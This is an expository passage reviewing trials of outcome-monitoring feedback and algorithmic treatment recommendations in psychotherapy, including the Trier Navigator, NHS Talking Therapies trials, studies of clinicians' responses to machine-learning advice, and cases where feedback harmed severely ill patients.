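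These results come from one clinic that excluded patients with acute suicidality, psychosis or substance disorders. They also can't show that solving any of these problems would get a patient back on track. Schilling and colleagues accept that, after a life event, a therapist may reasonably decide to continue with the existing plan.

### What the trial found

The researchers published the trial's results in 2022. They had randomly assigned 538 patients to two groups. Therapists could use the system for 335 patients and worked without it for the other 203. As in Lambert's trials, the same therapists treated patients in both groups.

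On average, patients did not have significantly better outcomes when their therapists had the flags and the problem-solving material.

The feedback may still have been useful. In De Jong and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average effect of feedback was 0.15, which a simple comparison of groups this size would detect only about four times in ten. If a third of the patients went off track, a comparison of just those patients would detect an effect of 0.36, the meta-analysis's figure for support tools, about two times in three.

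Using the same therapists for both groups may also have hidden some of the benefit. A therapist who learns from the system how to repair an alliance will probably also use that skill with comparison patients, whose flags are switched off. The researchers anticipated this and planned to ask therapists whether they had used the material with those patients.

The better-known result is that patients improved more when their therapists followed the strategy recommended for the first ten sessions, with an effect size of about 0.3. *Continuous outcome measurement in modern data-informed psychotherapies* (Lutz, Rubel and colleagues, 2022) specifies that this was early improvement. That article and the 2023 review both report the effect size, but neither mentions that feedback had no main effect, so a reader who knew the trial only from them would probably think it more successful than it was.

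The 0.3 is weaker evidence than the overall comparison because only access to the system was randomized, and therapists then chose whether to follow its recommendations. Suppose the system recommends problem-solving for two patients. One arrives each week with a practical problem to work on, so the therapist follows the recommendation. The other arrives in crisis, so the therapist spends the first sessions on motivation instead. The first patient will probably improve faster under either strategy, but the comparison would treat the difference as an effect of following the recommendation.

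Therapists who followed the recommendations, like those who used Lambert's support tools, may have been more conscientious or had easier patients. The researchers could adjust for differences they had measured, such as severity at intake, but not for everything that led a therapist to follow or ignore the advice.

The protocol's main hypotheses concerned patients who were not on track, and it listed no hypothesis that following the recommended strategy would improve results. An analysis of 377 patients from an earlier stage of the same project gave a figure of 0.2 for the first eight sessions, so it does not independently confirm the later figure.

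A stronger test would be to randomly assign patients either to the recommended strategy or to one the therapist chose, and ask therapists to keep to the assignment. Until someone runs such a trial, the 0.3 justifies taking a recommendation seriously, but not criticising a therapist who has a good reason to do something else.

### The therapists who benefit from feedback

The Trier researchers expected the system to work better for some therapists than for others, and had planned from the start to test this. Patients did better when their therapists were more aware of their symptoms, had a more positive attitude to feedback and were more confident in using it. The link between feedback and outcome also depended on how useful the therapist found the feedback.

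The last finding is hard to interpret because the usefulness ratings may have come from evaluations that the clinic's therapists filled in after each treatment ended, when they already knew how the patient had done. If so, a therapist may have called the feedback useful because the patient recovered.

An earlier trial by De Jong and colleagues (2012) avoids part of this problem because it measured therapists' commitment to using feedback at the start. Barkham and colleagues and the Trier protocol both summarise its results. More committed therapists were more likely to use the feedback, and their patients improved faster. Therapists who used it were also more effective with patients who were not on track. Patients improved more slowly if their therapists tended to trust their own opinions over outside information.

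The patients' outcomes came later, so they could not have caused the therapists' commitment. But committed therapists may also prepare better or listen more carefully, and their patients might have done just as well without the software.

Lutz and colleagues reported in 2015 that results depended on the combination of therapists' attitude to the system and the actions they took. According to the Trier protocol, therapists who had a positive attitude and responded with specific actions got the best results. Those who had a negative attitude but took many actions, which the protocol describes as probably uncoordinated, got the worst.

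This suggests that the number of changes a therapist makes after a flag is a poor measure of how well they respond. A therapist who distrusts the flag but feels obliged to act may try one thing after another without finding out what is wrong. But the patient's decline could also cause the changes, because a therapist has more reason to change things when a patient keeps getting worse. In either case, a clinic that checked only whether therapists made changes after flags would count some of the worst treatments as successes.

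Feedback may still help the therapists who need it most. Barkham and colleagues describe a reanalysis of six studies of the OQ-45 system, in which feedback narrowed the gap between more and less effective therapists. If so, a clinic would lose much of the benefit by giving the system only to therapists who ask for it.

### When therapists do nothing

It is difficult to count how often therapists ignore flags. The Trier software records how often and for how long a therapist opens the system, but a therapist can read every page and change nothing, or act on the emailed warning without logging in. A therapist who talks to the patient and then decides to continue as before has also responded to the flag, although this may look the same as ignoring it. The protocol therefore added ten questions, after each treatment, about what the therapist had changed because of the feedback.

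Other services provide indirect evidence. In Berkshire, only about half of the therapists with the tool said that they spent more time on difficult cases, and people tend to overstate this kind of effort. *Qualitative analysis of clinicians' perspectives* describes interviews with clinicians who used TREAT, a computerised decision aid, for patients with psychotic disorders. Most found it easy to use and helpful in consultations, and they generally liked its visual summary of the patient's results. But its treatment recommendations did not seem to change most of their decisions.

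Clinicians can like a system without following its advice. In some cases, the recommendation may have matched what they already planned to do. In others, the recommended treatment may not have been available. The interviews also showed that services needed to make these treatments more available, which more training in the software would not do.

Some therapists object to routine outcome monitoring itself. Barkham and colleagues cite research in which therapists worried that questionnaires were too narrow, did not suit patients with several problems, or interfered with the relationship with the patient. Therapists with these concerns used standard questionnaires less. The first two concerns are partly justified at Trier, where the flag depends on 11 questions about anxiety and depression. A patient whose main problem is an eating disorder could make progress that those questions don't measure.

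The Trier clinic tries to increase use of the Navigator through training. Trainees must take several courses on feedback and the problem-solving material before they see patients, and the clinic invites therapists with flagged patients to meetings where they can discuss the system's suggestions. In De Jong and colleagues' meta-analysis, training did not significantly change the effect of feedback on symptoms or dropout, but it did reduce the share of patients who deteriorated.

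### When therapists follow bad advice

Training that only encouraged therapists to follow the system would risk making them follow it blindly. Lutz and colleagues (2023) warn that therapists need special training and care to avoid this. Lutz, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *From Theory to Practice*, add that the recommendations give probabilities, which therapists must weigh for each patient. Trainees may be most at risk, because they have less experience to set against a recommendation and may worry about having to justify disagreeing with it.

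The Trier trial can't show how often therapists followed bad advice, because nobody knew which recommendations were wrong. To measure that, researchers have to deliberately give clinicians some incorrect advice.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Some descriptions came with a recommendation, presented as coming from a machine-learning system, and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if it agreed with the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

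Clinicians did not choose significantly better with recommendations than without them. They chose significantly worse when a recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily understood explanation. Explanations did not protect clinicians from bad advice, and brief, easily understood ones may have made it more persuasive.

Clinicians in another study were wary of good advice when they thought it came from AI. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues showed 83 psychiatrists correct and incorrect treatment recommendations for a hypothetical patient with depression. They told some of the psychiatrists that the advice came from AI and others that it came from another psychiatrist. The psychiatrists rated correct recommendations less favourably if they thought AI had produced them, but the supposed source made no such difference for incorrect ones.

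Neither experiment involved therapists or flags. The participants judged unfamiliar written cases, whereas a therapist at Trier has usually known a flagged patient for weeks and can ask the patient whether the suggestion makes sense. That should make errors easier to catch. But the experiments had an agreed right answer, while a therapist who works on the wrong problem may not find out for several sessions.

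Lutz and colleagues chose the nearest-neighbour method for the Trier system partly because clinicians can easily understand its explanation that the recommended strategy worked best for the most similar former patients. This explanation is accurate, but it sounds more convincing than a margin of 0.1 among at most 30 people justifies. The display would be more informative if it also showed how many patients each average came from and how uncertain the difference between the averages was.

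The orange symbols are the other explanation, and they are brief and easy to understand, like the explanations that accompanied clinicians' worst choices in the antidepressant experiment. A therapist who sees an orange symbol for emotion regulation may stop looking for other causes, although 35% of the patients who stayed on track had crossed the same cut-off. An easy precaution would be to write down a possible reason for the lack of progress before looking at the symbols. If the symbols suggest a different reason, the therapist can ask the patient about both.

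## Supervision, more intensive care and referral in England's talking-therapy services

The Trier system advises therapists on how to treat a flagged patient differently. In England, the clinician also has to consider whether the patient should move to another treatment, because the national programme for depression and anxiety provides treatment in steps. The programme is called NHS Talking Therapies, formerly Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT).

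Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, describe the steps as they stood in 2018 and 2019. Most patients start with low-intensity treatment, guided self-help based on CBT. A psychological wellbeing practitioner supports them in up to eight 30-minute sessions, individually, in a group, or by telephone alongside an online course. Patients who are still unwell can then "step up" to high-intensity treatment, up to 20 one-hour sessions of CBT, counselling or another established therapy. People with severe impairment or certain diagnoses, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, can start with high-intensity treatment.

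In theory, a patient whom the first treatment fails will eventually get a stronger one under stepped care. Reviews of trials have found that patients in stepped care recover somewhat more often than those in usual care. But services assume that stepped care works as well as offering everyone the longer therapy, and costs less. Hill, Kuyken and Richards (2014), in *Developing stepped care treatment for depression (STEPS)*, pointed out that no trial had tested this.

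### What therapists had to do about a red signal

Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*, tested flags in eight NHS organisations. They randomly assigned 77 therapists to work with or without the flags and followed 2,233 of their patients. Because no therapist worked both ways, the trial avoided the spillover between groups that was possible at Trier. About 70% of the therapists provided high-intensity treatment, and the rest provided guided self-help.

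All the therapists could see graphs of each patient's PHQ-9 (depression) and GAD-7 (anxiety) scores. In the feedback group, the graphs also showed the expected treatment response, based on earlier patients with the same starting score. A red signal appeared when either score rose above the upper limit of an 80% prediction interval, the range expected to contain 80% of similar patients' scores.

The therapists with flags attended one training session of six and a half hours, where they learned a five-part procedure:

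1. Look at the graph with the patient at the start of every session.
2. If there is a red signal, discuss it with the patient and look for possible obstacles to improvement.
3. Give flagged patients priority in discussions with the supervisor.
4. Use both conversations to make a plan for dealing with the obstacles.
5. Check the later scores to see whether the plan is working.

The procedure required two conversations and a plan, but did not specify what the plan should contain. A therapist could propose more intensive treatment or just a different homework exercise.

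### What happened to the flagged patients

The software classified 58% of patients in each group as not on track, but therapists in the comparison group did not see these classifications. The table compares the flagged patients in the two groups. Reliable change means a change of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 5 on the GAD-7.

| Flagged patients | Therapist saw the flags (678) | Usual care (610) |
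|---|---|---|
| Average PHQ-9 score, before and after | 14.5 → 10.9 | 15.5 → 12.5 |
| Average GAD-7 score, before and after | 13.8 → 10.1 | 14.3 → 11.3 |
| Reliably improved | 61% | 52% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Dropped out | 25% | 25% |

The clearest benefit of showing therapists the flags was that significantly fewer patients deteriorated. On these figures, a service would prevent roughly one deterioration for every 22 flagged patients. The difference in reliable improvement was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' initial severity and differences between therapists.

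In the paper's main statistical model, which allows for differences in starting symptoms, flagged patients ended about 0.8 points lower on the 27-point PHQ-9 and 0.5 points lower on the 21-point GAD-7 if their therapist saw the flags, an effect size of only about 0.1 on each. The paper also gives larger effect sizes for flagged patients, 0.23 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, but these compare only final scores, and the flagged patients in the feedback group had started with slightly milder symptoms.

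Unflagged patients do not seem to have done worse when supervisors gave priority to flagged ones. In the feedback group, 77% of unflagged patients reliably improved, compared with 70% in usual care.

Red signals were too common in this trial to justify a transfer by themselves. If every red signal had led to a transfer, the services would have moved more than half of their patients, and about half of those transferred would have improved reliably where they were. Some of the patients who improved would still have been unwell at the end, since reliable improvement is not the same as recovery, but most could presumably have waited a few sessions while the therapist tried something simpler.

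The number of flags also limits what supervision can do. A full-time therapist in these services had about an hour of supervision a week. If ten of the therapist's current patients had red signals, dividing the hour among them would allow six minutes each and leave no time for other patients. A supervisor would have to choose among the flagged patients, perhaps starting with those whose scores were still rising.

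The researchers had no data on how often therapists discussed the flags with patients or supervisors. The trial therefore tested the whole package of software, training and instructions, and we can't tell whether the supervision contributed anything.

### What the flags cost

Delgadillo, McMillan and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effectiveness of feedback-informed psychological treatment*, calculated the cost of treatment in the same trial, including the training and the therapists' time in sessions. Treatment with flags cost £15.17 more per patient than usual care, which cost about £270. The difference was not statistically significant, and the flags might have saved money.

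Over the whole sample, 8.1% more patients reliably improved with flags than without. The extra cost was about £187 for each additional patient who improved. Some of this paid for training, which would not have to be repeated for every new group of patients, so the cost per patient should fall over time.

The benefit behind the £187 figure is less certain than it may appear. The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 12.0 percentage points for the extra improvement, which is about what a simple calculation gives if it ignores that patients of the same therapist tend to have similar results. In the paper's own regression, which accounts for this, the improvement just missed statistical significance. If the true benefit is smaller than estimated, each additional improvement costs more than £187, but even at several times that amount the flags would be fairly cheap.

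### Whether it helps to tell the supervisor

A Scottish study, summarised by Davidson, Allan and colleagues for the Scottish government's Chief Scientist Office, looked more directly at supervision. In one group, the therapist and supervisor both received an alert when a patient was failing to progress, and were supposed to discuss it. In the other group, only the therapist received feedback, once a month.

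Patients improved at the same rate in the groups with and without alerts, including patients who had failed to progress at some point. Patients in the alert group had fewer sessions, six compared with nine. Their therapists also rated them as having improved less, although the patients' own scores did not differ. The alerts may have made the therapists less optimistic, which could be useful because therapists often overestimate progress.

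The shorter treatments could be a real saving, since a supervisor may find it easier than the therapist to suggest ending a therapy that isn't helping. But the sample was small, and the groups differed both in whether the supervisor got feedback and in how quickly the therapist got it, so supervision may not have caused the saving.

Supervision can't help if no one brings the flag to it. *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* (Lucock, Halstead and colleagues, 2015) studied two NHS services in West Yorkshire for people with more severe and lasting problems than most Talking Therapies patients. After session 4, therapists received a report with a green, amber or red light and the patient's answers to a version of Lambert's checklist. The researchers collected the therapists' views through questionnaires and review meetings.

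Therapists rarely took a report to supervision, and hardly ever responded to one by changing the treatment or consulting the support manual. They also tended to discuss the feedback with the patient less often when the light was red, which is when the discussion matters most. Lucock and colleagues suggest that therapists may be uncomfortable with bad news about their own work, but call this speculation.

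Some of the obstacles were practical. The software crashed repeatedly, which discouraged therapists from looking at the graphs. Clinics without enough administrative staff struggled to collect the questionnaires on time. The smaller service, which had one site, produced reports for 95% of the treatments that lasted at least five sessions. The larger service, which had three sites and was reorganised during the study, produced them for only 66%.

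Better software would fix those problems, but not the therapists' reservations about the feedback itself. Only three of the 15 who filled in the final questionnaire said the feedback had identified anything they did not already know. Some objected to calling patients "not on track" during a difficult phase of therapy, such as work on traumatic memories, when feeling worse for a while may be part of the treatment. A few doubted that questionnaires could measure their patients' gains at all.

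The therapists who objected were right about temporary setbacks, but only for a minority of patients. Of the 26 patients with a red light, 5 had reliably improved by the end of therapy, 12 ended about where they had started, and 9 had reliably deteriorated. In West Yorkshire, a red light meant that the patient's score had worsened by at least 5 points on a 40-point scale, whereas a red signal in the Talking Therapies trial could simply mean slow progress. That probably explains much of why 19% of flagged patients improved in West Yorkshire, compared with 52% under usual care in the trial, although the West Yorkshire patients were also more severely ill. A therapist who is thinking of moving a patient should therefore find out what the flag measures, because actual worsening is a much better reason for a move than slow progress.

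### Sending patients straight to longer therapy

Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues tried to choose the right step at the start so that patients would not have to move halfway through treatment. They randomly assigned 30 practitioners at four services in northern England to assess new patients with or without an algorithm's advice. The practitioners did not treat the patients they assessed.

The algorithm used each patient's symptoms, impairment, personality traits, employment and ethnicity to estimate the chance of recovery from depression and anxiety. It classified 24% of the 951 patients as "complex", meaning a poorer prognosis, and recommended that they start with high-intensity treatment. It recommended guided self-help for the others, except those whose diagnosis already entitled them to high-intensity treatment. The practitioner and patient discussed the recommendation before deciding.

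Recovery from depression in the table means a final PHQ-9 score below 10 after an improvement of at least 6 points.

| | With the algorithm's advice | Usual stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Started with high-intensity treatment | 49% | 21% |
| Recovered from depression, all patients | 52% | 45% |
| Recovered, poorer prognosis | 39% | 34% |
| Recovered, better prognosis | 58% | 48% |
| Decisions that matched the algorithm | 90% | 63% |

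The practitioners followed the algorithm's recommendation in nine decisions out of ten. When practitioners could not see the recommendation, 63% of decisions matched it anyway, so the algorithm clearly changed what they did, although they would have made many of the same decisions without it. Following advice is easier at an assessment than in the middle of therapy, because neither the practitioner nor the patient has committed to another plan.

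Overall, significantly more patients recovered from depression with the algorithm's advice. But the patients with a poorer prognosis, for whom the researchers had designed the system, did not do significantly better. There were only 225 of them, and the result is compatible with anything from some harm to a large benefit. Delgadillo and colleagues suggest some of these patients may have had chronic conditions that no treatment in the programme could help.

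The patients with a better prognosis did benefit significantly, which is odd, because the algorithm mostly recommended the same guided self-help that they would have received anyway. One possible explanation is that at least 126 of them in the algorithm group started with high-intensity treatment instead, presumably because of their diagnosis or because they and the practitioner preferred it. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit may have come from giving more people longer therapy rather than from choosing the right people. If so, a service could get similar results without an algorithm by offering high-intensity treatment to more patients.

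The strategy cost an extra £104.50 per patient. It had an even chance of being cost-effective if the NHS was willing to pay £1,320 for each additional patient who reliably improved. That is about seven times the £187 estimated for feedback. Both figures are uncertain and come from different trials, but the gap is large enough that it seems sensible to try feedback and a discussion before a more expensive treatment.

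The comparison also had two features that may have favoured the algorithm. The researchers measured each patient's outcome at the last session, so people in longer treatments had more time to recover. They also included only patients who attended at least one treatment session. This would have excluded anyone who gave up while waiting for treatment, and the waiting lists were longer for high-intensity treatment.

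### Moving a patient after treatment has started

Neither of the English trials shows whether a flagged patient should change treatment. In the stratified-care trial, the algorithm's recommendation came before treatment began. In the feedback trial, no patient in the data had two treatments from different therapists, such as guided self-help followed by CBT. The support for moving a flagged patient to more intensive treatment comes from guidelines and from trials that tested whole programmes of stepped care.

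Some of those programmes had explicit rules for when to intensify treatment. In a German trial, *Cost-effectiveness of guideline-based stepped and collaborative care versus treatment as usual*, family doctors checked patients' PHQ-9 scores regularly, and the programme recommended more intensive treatment if depression had not improved by at least 20% since the last contact. A patient who scored 15 would need to drop to 12 or below to stay on the same step. The researchers compared the entire programme with usual care, so even a good result could not show that 20% was the right threshold or that the patients who moved to more intensive treatment benefited from the change.

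English services may move too few patients to more intensive treatment. In the stepped-care half of the stratified-care trial, 289 patients started with low-intensity treatment, and only 28 of them (about one in ten) later received high-intensity treatment. More than half of the patients with depression in this group did not recover. Some of the patients who weren't moved will have dropped out, declined further treatment or improved enough to be satisfied. But a flag could prompt the practitioner to offer high-intensity treatment before the patient leaves.

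Most of the therapists in the feedback trial already provided high-intensity treatment, the highest step in the programme. The remaining options for their flagged patients were a different therapist, a different therapy, medication, referral to a specialist service, or ending treatment.

**A different therapist.** About 11% of the variation in patients' final scores in the feedback trial was associated with which therapist they had. Patients whose therapist was one standard deviation better than average ended about 1.6 points lower on the PHQ-9, roughly twice the benefit that flagged patients got from feedback. But a patient transferred to whoever is free will, on average, get a therapist no better than the last one. A transfer makes more sense when there is a specific problem between the patient and therapist that they have tried and failed to solve. None of these trials randomly assigned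 flagged patients to a new therapist.

The evidence for switching to **a different therapy** is also indirect. The models that match patients to therapies, which had only small average advantages in new patients, make their recommendations before treatment, so they do not use the most important new information, that the patient has tried one therapy and it has not worked. A switch is easiest to justify when the first therapy was aimed at the wrong problem, for example if the therapist learns of a trauma while treating the patient for depression.

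Stepped-care programmes often bring in medication when earlier steps have failed. Seekles, van Straten and colleagues (2011), in *Stepped care treatment for depression and anxiety in primary care*, randomly assigned 120 Dutch patients to usual care or to a programme of watchful waiting, then guided self-help, then a short problem-solving therapy, and finally medication or specialist care. Like the German trial, this one tested the programme as a whole, so it could not isolate the effect of adding medication after therapy had failed. In the English stratified-care trial, 58% of patients already had a prescription when they were assessed, so for most patients in such a service, a referral for medication would mean asking the doctor to review the existing drug and dose, or to check whether the patient is taking it.

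**Ending treatment.** de Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz (2022), in *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, say that patients who have made no progress after one or two years are unlikely to improve if the same treatment continues, but that many therapists neither stop nor offer an alternative. They say this may be because patients feel supported by the therapist or fear getting worse without therapy, or because therapists don't want to disappoint patients or admit that the treatment isn't working. These observations are background to an interview study at a Dutch institute for personality disorders, not trial results. They also concern treatments far longer than those in English Talking Therapies, so they give no reason to stop after one flag at session 4.

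### What a move costs

A full course of high-intensity treatment takes up to 20 hours of a therapist's time, compared with up to four hours for individual guided self-help. Each patient who steps up may therefore use as many hours as five patients in guided self-help, and someone else on the high-intensity waiting list will wait longer. The stratified-care trial's cost analysis covered only its own patients and left out any harm from such delays.

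The patient usually has to wait as well. If the first treatment ends at referral, a patient just flagged as doing badly may get no help for weeks or months. To reduce that risk, the therapist could put the patient on the waiting list while trying the plan agreed in supervision, and cancel the place if the scores recover. If they don't, the first therapist could keep in touch until the new treatment starts.

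A new therapist also has to earn the patient's trust, and the patient may have to repeat a painful story. Some patients will take the transfer as a sign that they have failed or that the therapist wants to be rid of them. These problems matter less for a patient who has had three telephone calls about a self-help course than for one who has spent fifteen sessions with the same therapist, so a transfer is generally easier to justify early in low-intensity treatment.

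Unlike the other options, ending an unsuccessful treatment frees a place. De Wilde Brand and colleagues point out that this can shorten waiting lists and give the patient a chance to try something more effective. But the patient only gets that chance if another treatment is available and someone arranges it. Otherwise, the service saves money and the patient is discharged while still unwell.

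## Trials in which feedback failed or did harm

In three trials, some patients did worse even though the researchers changed little except who saw the questionnaire scores. The patients in these trials were more severely ill than those in most of the successful trials.

### Crisis patients in Amsterdam

*Feedback-informed treatment in emergency psychiatry* (Van Oenen, Schipper and colleagues, 2016) studied a crisis team that treats outpatients for up to six months. Its patients needed help within 24 hours, for reasons such as a risk of suicide or a sudden loss of social support. The most common diagnoses were adjustment disorder, depression and psychosis.

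The researchers randomly assigned patients to treatment with or without feedback. Before each session, patients in the feedback group rated their well-being on four short scales and received a printed result, which they discussed with the therapist at the start of the session. At the end, they rated and discussed the session itself. No software flagged patients, but therapists had to consult a colleague and consider other treatments if a patient's ratings did not improve over the first few sessions. Patients in the comparison group filled in questionnaires every six weeks, and neither they nor their therapists saw the results. The same therapists treated both groups.

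The main outcome was the average score on the Brief Symptom Inventory, a 53-item questionnaire on which higher scores mean more severe symptoms. The table shows in brackets how many patients completed it.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average score at the start | 1.80 (149) | 1.88 (138) |
| Average score at six weeks | 1.51 (96) | 1.30 (92) |
| Average score at twelve weeks | 1.22 (72) | 1.26 (57) |
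| Improved by more than half a standard deviation at six weeks | 32% | 51% |

At six weeks, patients with feedback had improved significantly less than patients without it. At twelve weeks, the end point the researchers had chosen in advance, the groups no longer differed. Only 129 of the 287 patients completed the questionnaire at twelve weeks, and 94 had already ended treatment. The feedback group may have caught up, or some of the patients who were behind at six weeks may have left without catching up.

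At six weeks, the groups did not differ on the four short scales that patients discussed with their therapists. The difference appeared only on questionnaires that the therapists did not see. Van Oenen and colleagues suggest that patients may have answered more favourably when they knew the therapist would see their answers. A clinic that judged its feedback system only by the scales used for feedback would have missed the problem.

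The comparison patients filled out forms too rarely for the researchers to tell which of them were not on track. The trial therefore cannot show whether the harm came from discouraging scores or from the extra forms and discussions that every patient in the feedback group had.

### Outpatients in Santiago

*In Psychotherapy With Severe Patients Discouraging News May Be Worse Than No News* (Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano, 2018) describes a trial that did use flags, with 547 patients of 28 therapists at a Chilean mental health centre for people on low and middle incomes. Most patients had depression, about 90% were taking psychiatric medication, and half attended six sessions or fewer.

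The researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of five groups. In one, the therapist received no feedback. In the others, the therapist received one of the following every week:

- the patient's answers to the OQ-30, a 30-question version of Lambert's questionnaire
- the patient's answers to a questionnaire about the therapeutic alliance
- both sets of answers
- Lambert's progress report, with a graph and a warning if the patient was not on track

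The therapists had no checklist of causes and no instructions on how to respond. The researchers left these out to test something that a poorly funded service could afford.

None of the four kinds of feedback significantly affected symptoms, attendance or the alliance, even among patients who were not on track. Patients improved by an average of 10.4 points on the 120-point OQ-30 when the therapist received no feedback, and by 7.9 when the therapist received the progress report.

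The evidence of harm comes from two analyses of more severely ill patients. Among patients who had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, symptoms fell significantly faster without feedback than with the progress report or either form of feedback that included the OQ-30 answers. The same was true of off-track patients who had started with high scores, but seeing the OQ-30 answers seemed to help off-track patients who had started with low scores.

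### Patients with personality disorders

The third trial tested whether it matters who receives the feedback. De Jong, Segaar and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse effects of outcome monitoring feedback in patients with personality disorders*, randomly assigned 112 day patients and 94 inpatients to three groups. In one group, only the therapist received feedback from weekly OQ-45 scores; in another, both the therapist and patient did; and in the third, nobody did.

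The patients who did worse were not on track, received the feedback along with their therapist, and had either a cluster B personality disorder (such as borderline or narcissistic) or one that fits no specific category. Their OQ-45 scores rose during the first six months of therapy, meaning that they reported more distress. The researchers found no such effect in patients with cluster C disorders (such as avoidant or dependent). The researchers reported the increase only for those six months, so it is not evidence of lasting harm.

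### Does bad news discourage people?

Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano suggest that repeated bad news may have discouraged therapists or made them insecure. Van Oenen and colleagues suggest that it demoralised patients, who had to look at their low scores before every session. They add that people in a crisis may be unable to reflect on their progress and want someone to take charge rather than ask how the treatment is going.

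None of the three trials is known to have measured hope or morale, so these explanations are guesses made after the results came in. They are also somewhat hard to reconcile with each other. In Santiago, patients saw the feedback only if the therapist chose to share it, so any discouragement would have had to work mainly through the therapist. But in the personality disorder trial, the reported harm occurred only when patients also received the feedback.

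The Chilean researchers interviewed 27 of their 28 therapists afterwards. About 65% said they had used the feedback at least sometimes, and most of these thought it had helped. Those who had not used it said they forgot or had no time. The interviews therefore gave no sign that feedback had discouraged the therapists, but the researchers did not ask about each kind of feedback separately, and a therapist might not notice or admit being discouraged.

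Feedback may still discourage some therapists. *Exploring therapist characteristics as potential moderators of the effects of client feedback* suggests, as a hypothesis for further study, that feedback can correct the biases of confident therapists but may make those with little confidence in their abilities more insecure.

There is also some evidence that sharing scores does not discourage patients in general. *The short-term effect on alliance and satisfaction of using patient feedback scales* reports a trial that tested the same short scales as the Amsterdam trial in ordinary psychiatric outpatients. After six weeks, patients who used the scales were more motivated for treatment than those who did not. Patients in this trial started with an average well-being score of 18.8, compared with 13.1 in Amsterdam (higher is better). The different results would fit the idea that only severely ill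 patients find such scores demoralising, but the two trials differed in many other ways.

### Other explanations

The lack of support tools could explain why feedback did not help in Santiago. It explains harm less convincingly, because a therapist who does not know how to respond to a warning can carry on as before. It also fits Amsterdam less well, because therapists there had to consult a colleague about patients who were not improving.

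The same applies to a setting with little room to change treatment. A Chilean therapist who received a warning at the fourth session might have had only two sessions left. Programmes for personality disorders can also be hard to adjust for one person. The Dutch programme that de Wilde Brand and colleagues studied offers group therapy several times a week for up to 18 months, so an individual therapist controls only part of the treatment. But a fixed programme alone should have made feedback useless in the personality disorder trial, not harmful. A fixed programme might do harm when combined with discouragement, since bad news is probably harder to take when nobody can act on it.

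**An unsuitable questionnaire** could plausibly explain the result of the personality disorder trial. These patients' symptoms tend to fall in the first months of treatment, while their personality functioning may take more than six months to improve. A patient could be making slow progress that the OQ-45 does not measure and still trigger regular warnings of failure. In de Wilde Brand and colleagues' interview study, therapists preferred an interview about borderline symptoms to the general questionnaires because they learned more from it about the course of treatment.

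Their patients also said that repeated assessment made them more aware of their symptoms. If feedback had the same effect in the personality disorder trial, patients may have reported more distress without feeling worse. This explanation fits the Amsterdam result less well, because both groups there completed the same outcome questionnaires on the same schedule.

Chance is a serious possible explanation for the results of all three trials, especially the one in Santiago. The researchers there tested whether about ten characteristics of patients and therapists changed the effect of feedback on three outcomes, first among all patients and then among those who were not on track. They found three significant results in about 60 tests, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. Only about 58 patients had previously been in hospital, or about a dozen in each group.

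The two findings of harm also support each other less than they first appear to. A previous hospital stay mattered only in the analysis of all patients, and a high starting score mattered only in the analysis of patients who were not on track. If feedback harms severely ill patients, both signs of severity should probably have mattered in both analyses.

The personality disorder trial also had a problem with small numbers. If a third of its 206 patients were not on track, each group would have contained only about 23 such patients, before the researchers divided them by diagnosis.

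The Amsterdam result is harder to dismiss, because the difference at six weeks was found in the whole sample and on two questionnaires. But it was not the main end point, and about a third of the patients had not completed the questionnaires at six weeks. Together, the three trials are a good reason to monitor how feedback affects severely ill patients, but they are not enough to conclude that it generally harms them. Other trials found a small average benefit from feedback, which does not rule out harm to some patients.

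### What a wrong flag could do

In these trials, the researchers did not separate correct flags from wrong ones. A wrong flag takes up some therapist time, as in the insomnia trial, and could also harm a patient who would otherwise have done well.

Being told about a flag might make a patient lose hope. Even if the therapist explains it kindly and accurately, the patient may remember only that a computer predicted the treatment would fail. Patients who expect no benefit may put less effort into the exercises. This harm is inferred, since none of these trials tested how a wrong forecast affects a patient's hope. Lambert's trials of written messages to patients came closest, and their results were mixed.

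The therapist might also put in less effort, perhaps without noticing. This too is an inference, and the limited evidence is mixed. Therapists in the insomnia trial showed no sign of neglecting flagged patients, but those who received alerts in the Scottish study gave fewer sessions, though without measurable harm.

The most serious risk is that the therapist and patient end or replace a treatment that was working, but slowly. Many of the flagged patients who improved under usual care in the English feedback trial might not have improved if treatment had stopped at the first red signal. No trial here tested such a rule. Stopping early was not the problem in Amsterdam, where treatment lasted about 104 days with feedback and 105 without.

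Careful handling reduces this risk but does not remove it. Suppose a patient with panic disorder has begun to enter crowded shops as an exercise, and her anxiety scores rise for three weeks. The algorithm flags her, and she and her therapist discuss the options and reasonably decide to switch to relaxation training. If the exercises were about to work, the switch has made her outcome worse. Nobody would find out, because her continued panic would seem to confirm the flag.

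### How a prediction can come true because people act on it

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a medical prediction model can harm patients when doctors use it to guide treatment, and still appear accurate. If doctors withhold an effective treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients do worse. The forecast then comes true because doctors acted on it, and the model continues to separate patients with good outcomes from those with bad ones.

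An invented example shows how this could happen in psychotherapy. A service has 100 patients, and its software flags 40 of them halfway through treatment. If everyone continues, 20 of the flagged patients and 12 of the others will still be unwell at the end. But the manager decides that flagged patients are wasting therapists' time and ends their treatment. Without the second half of treatment, 32 of them remain unwell instead of 20.

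| | Everyone continues | Service ends treatment after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients still unwell | 20 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Unflagged patients still unwell | 12 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Share of flags that look correct | 50% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67% | 79% |

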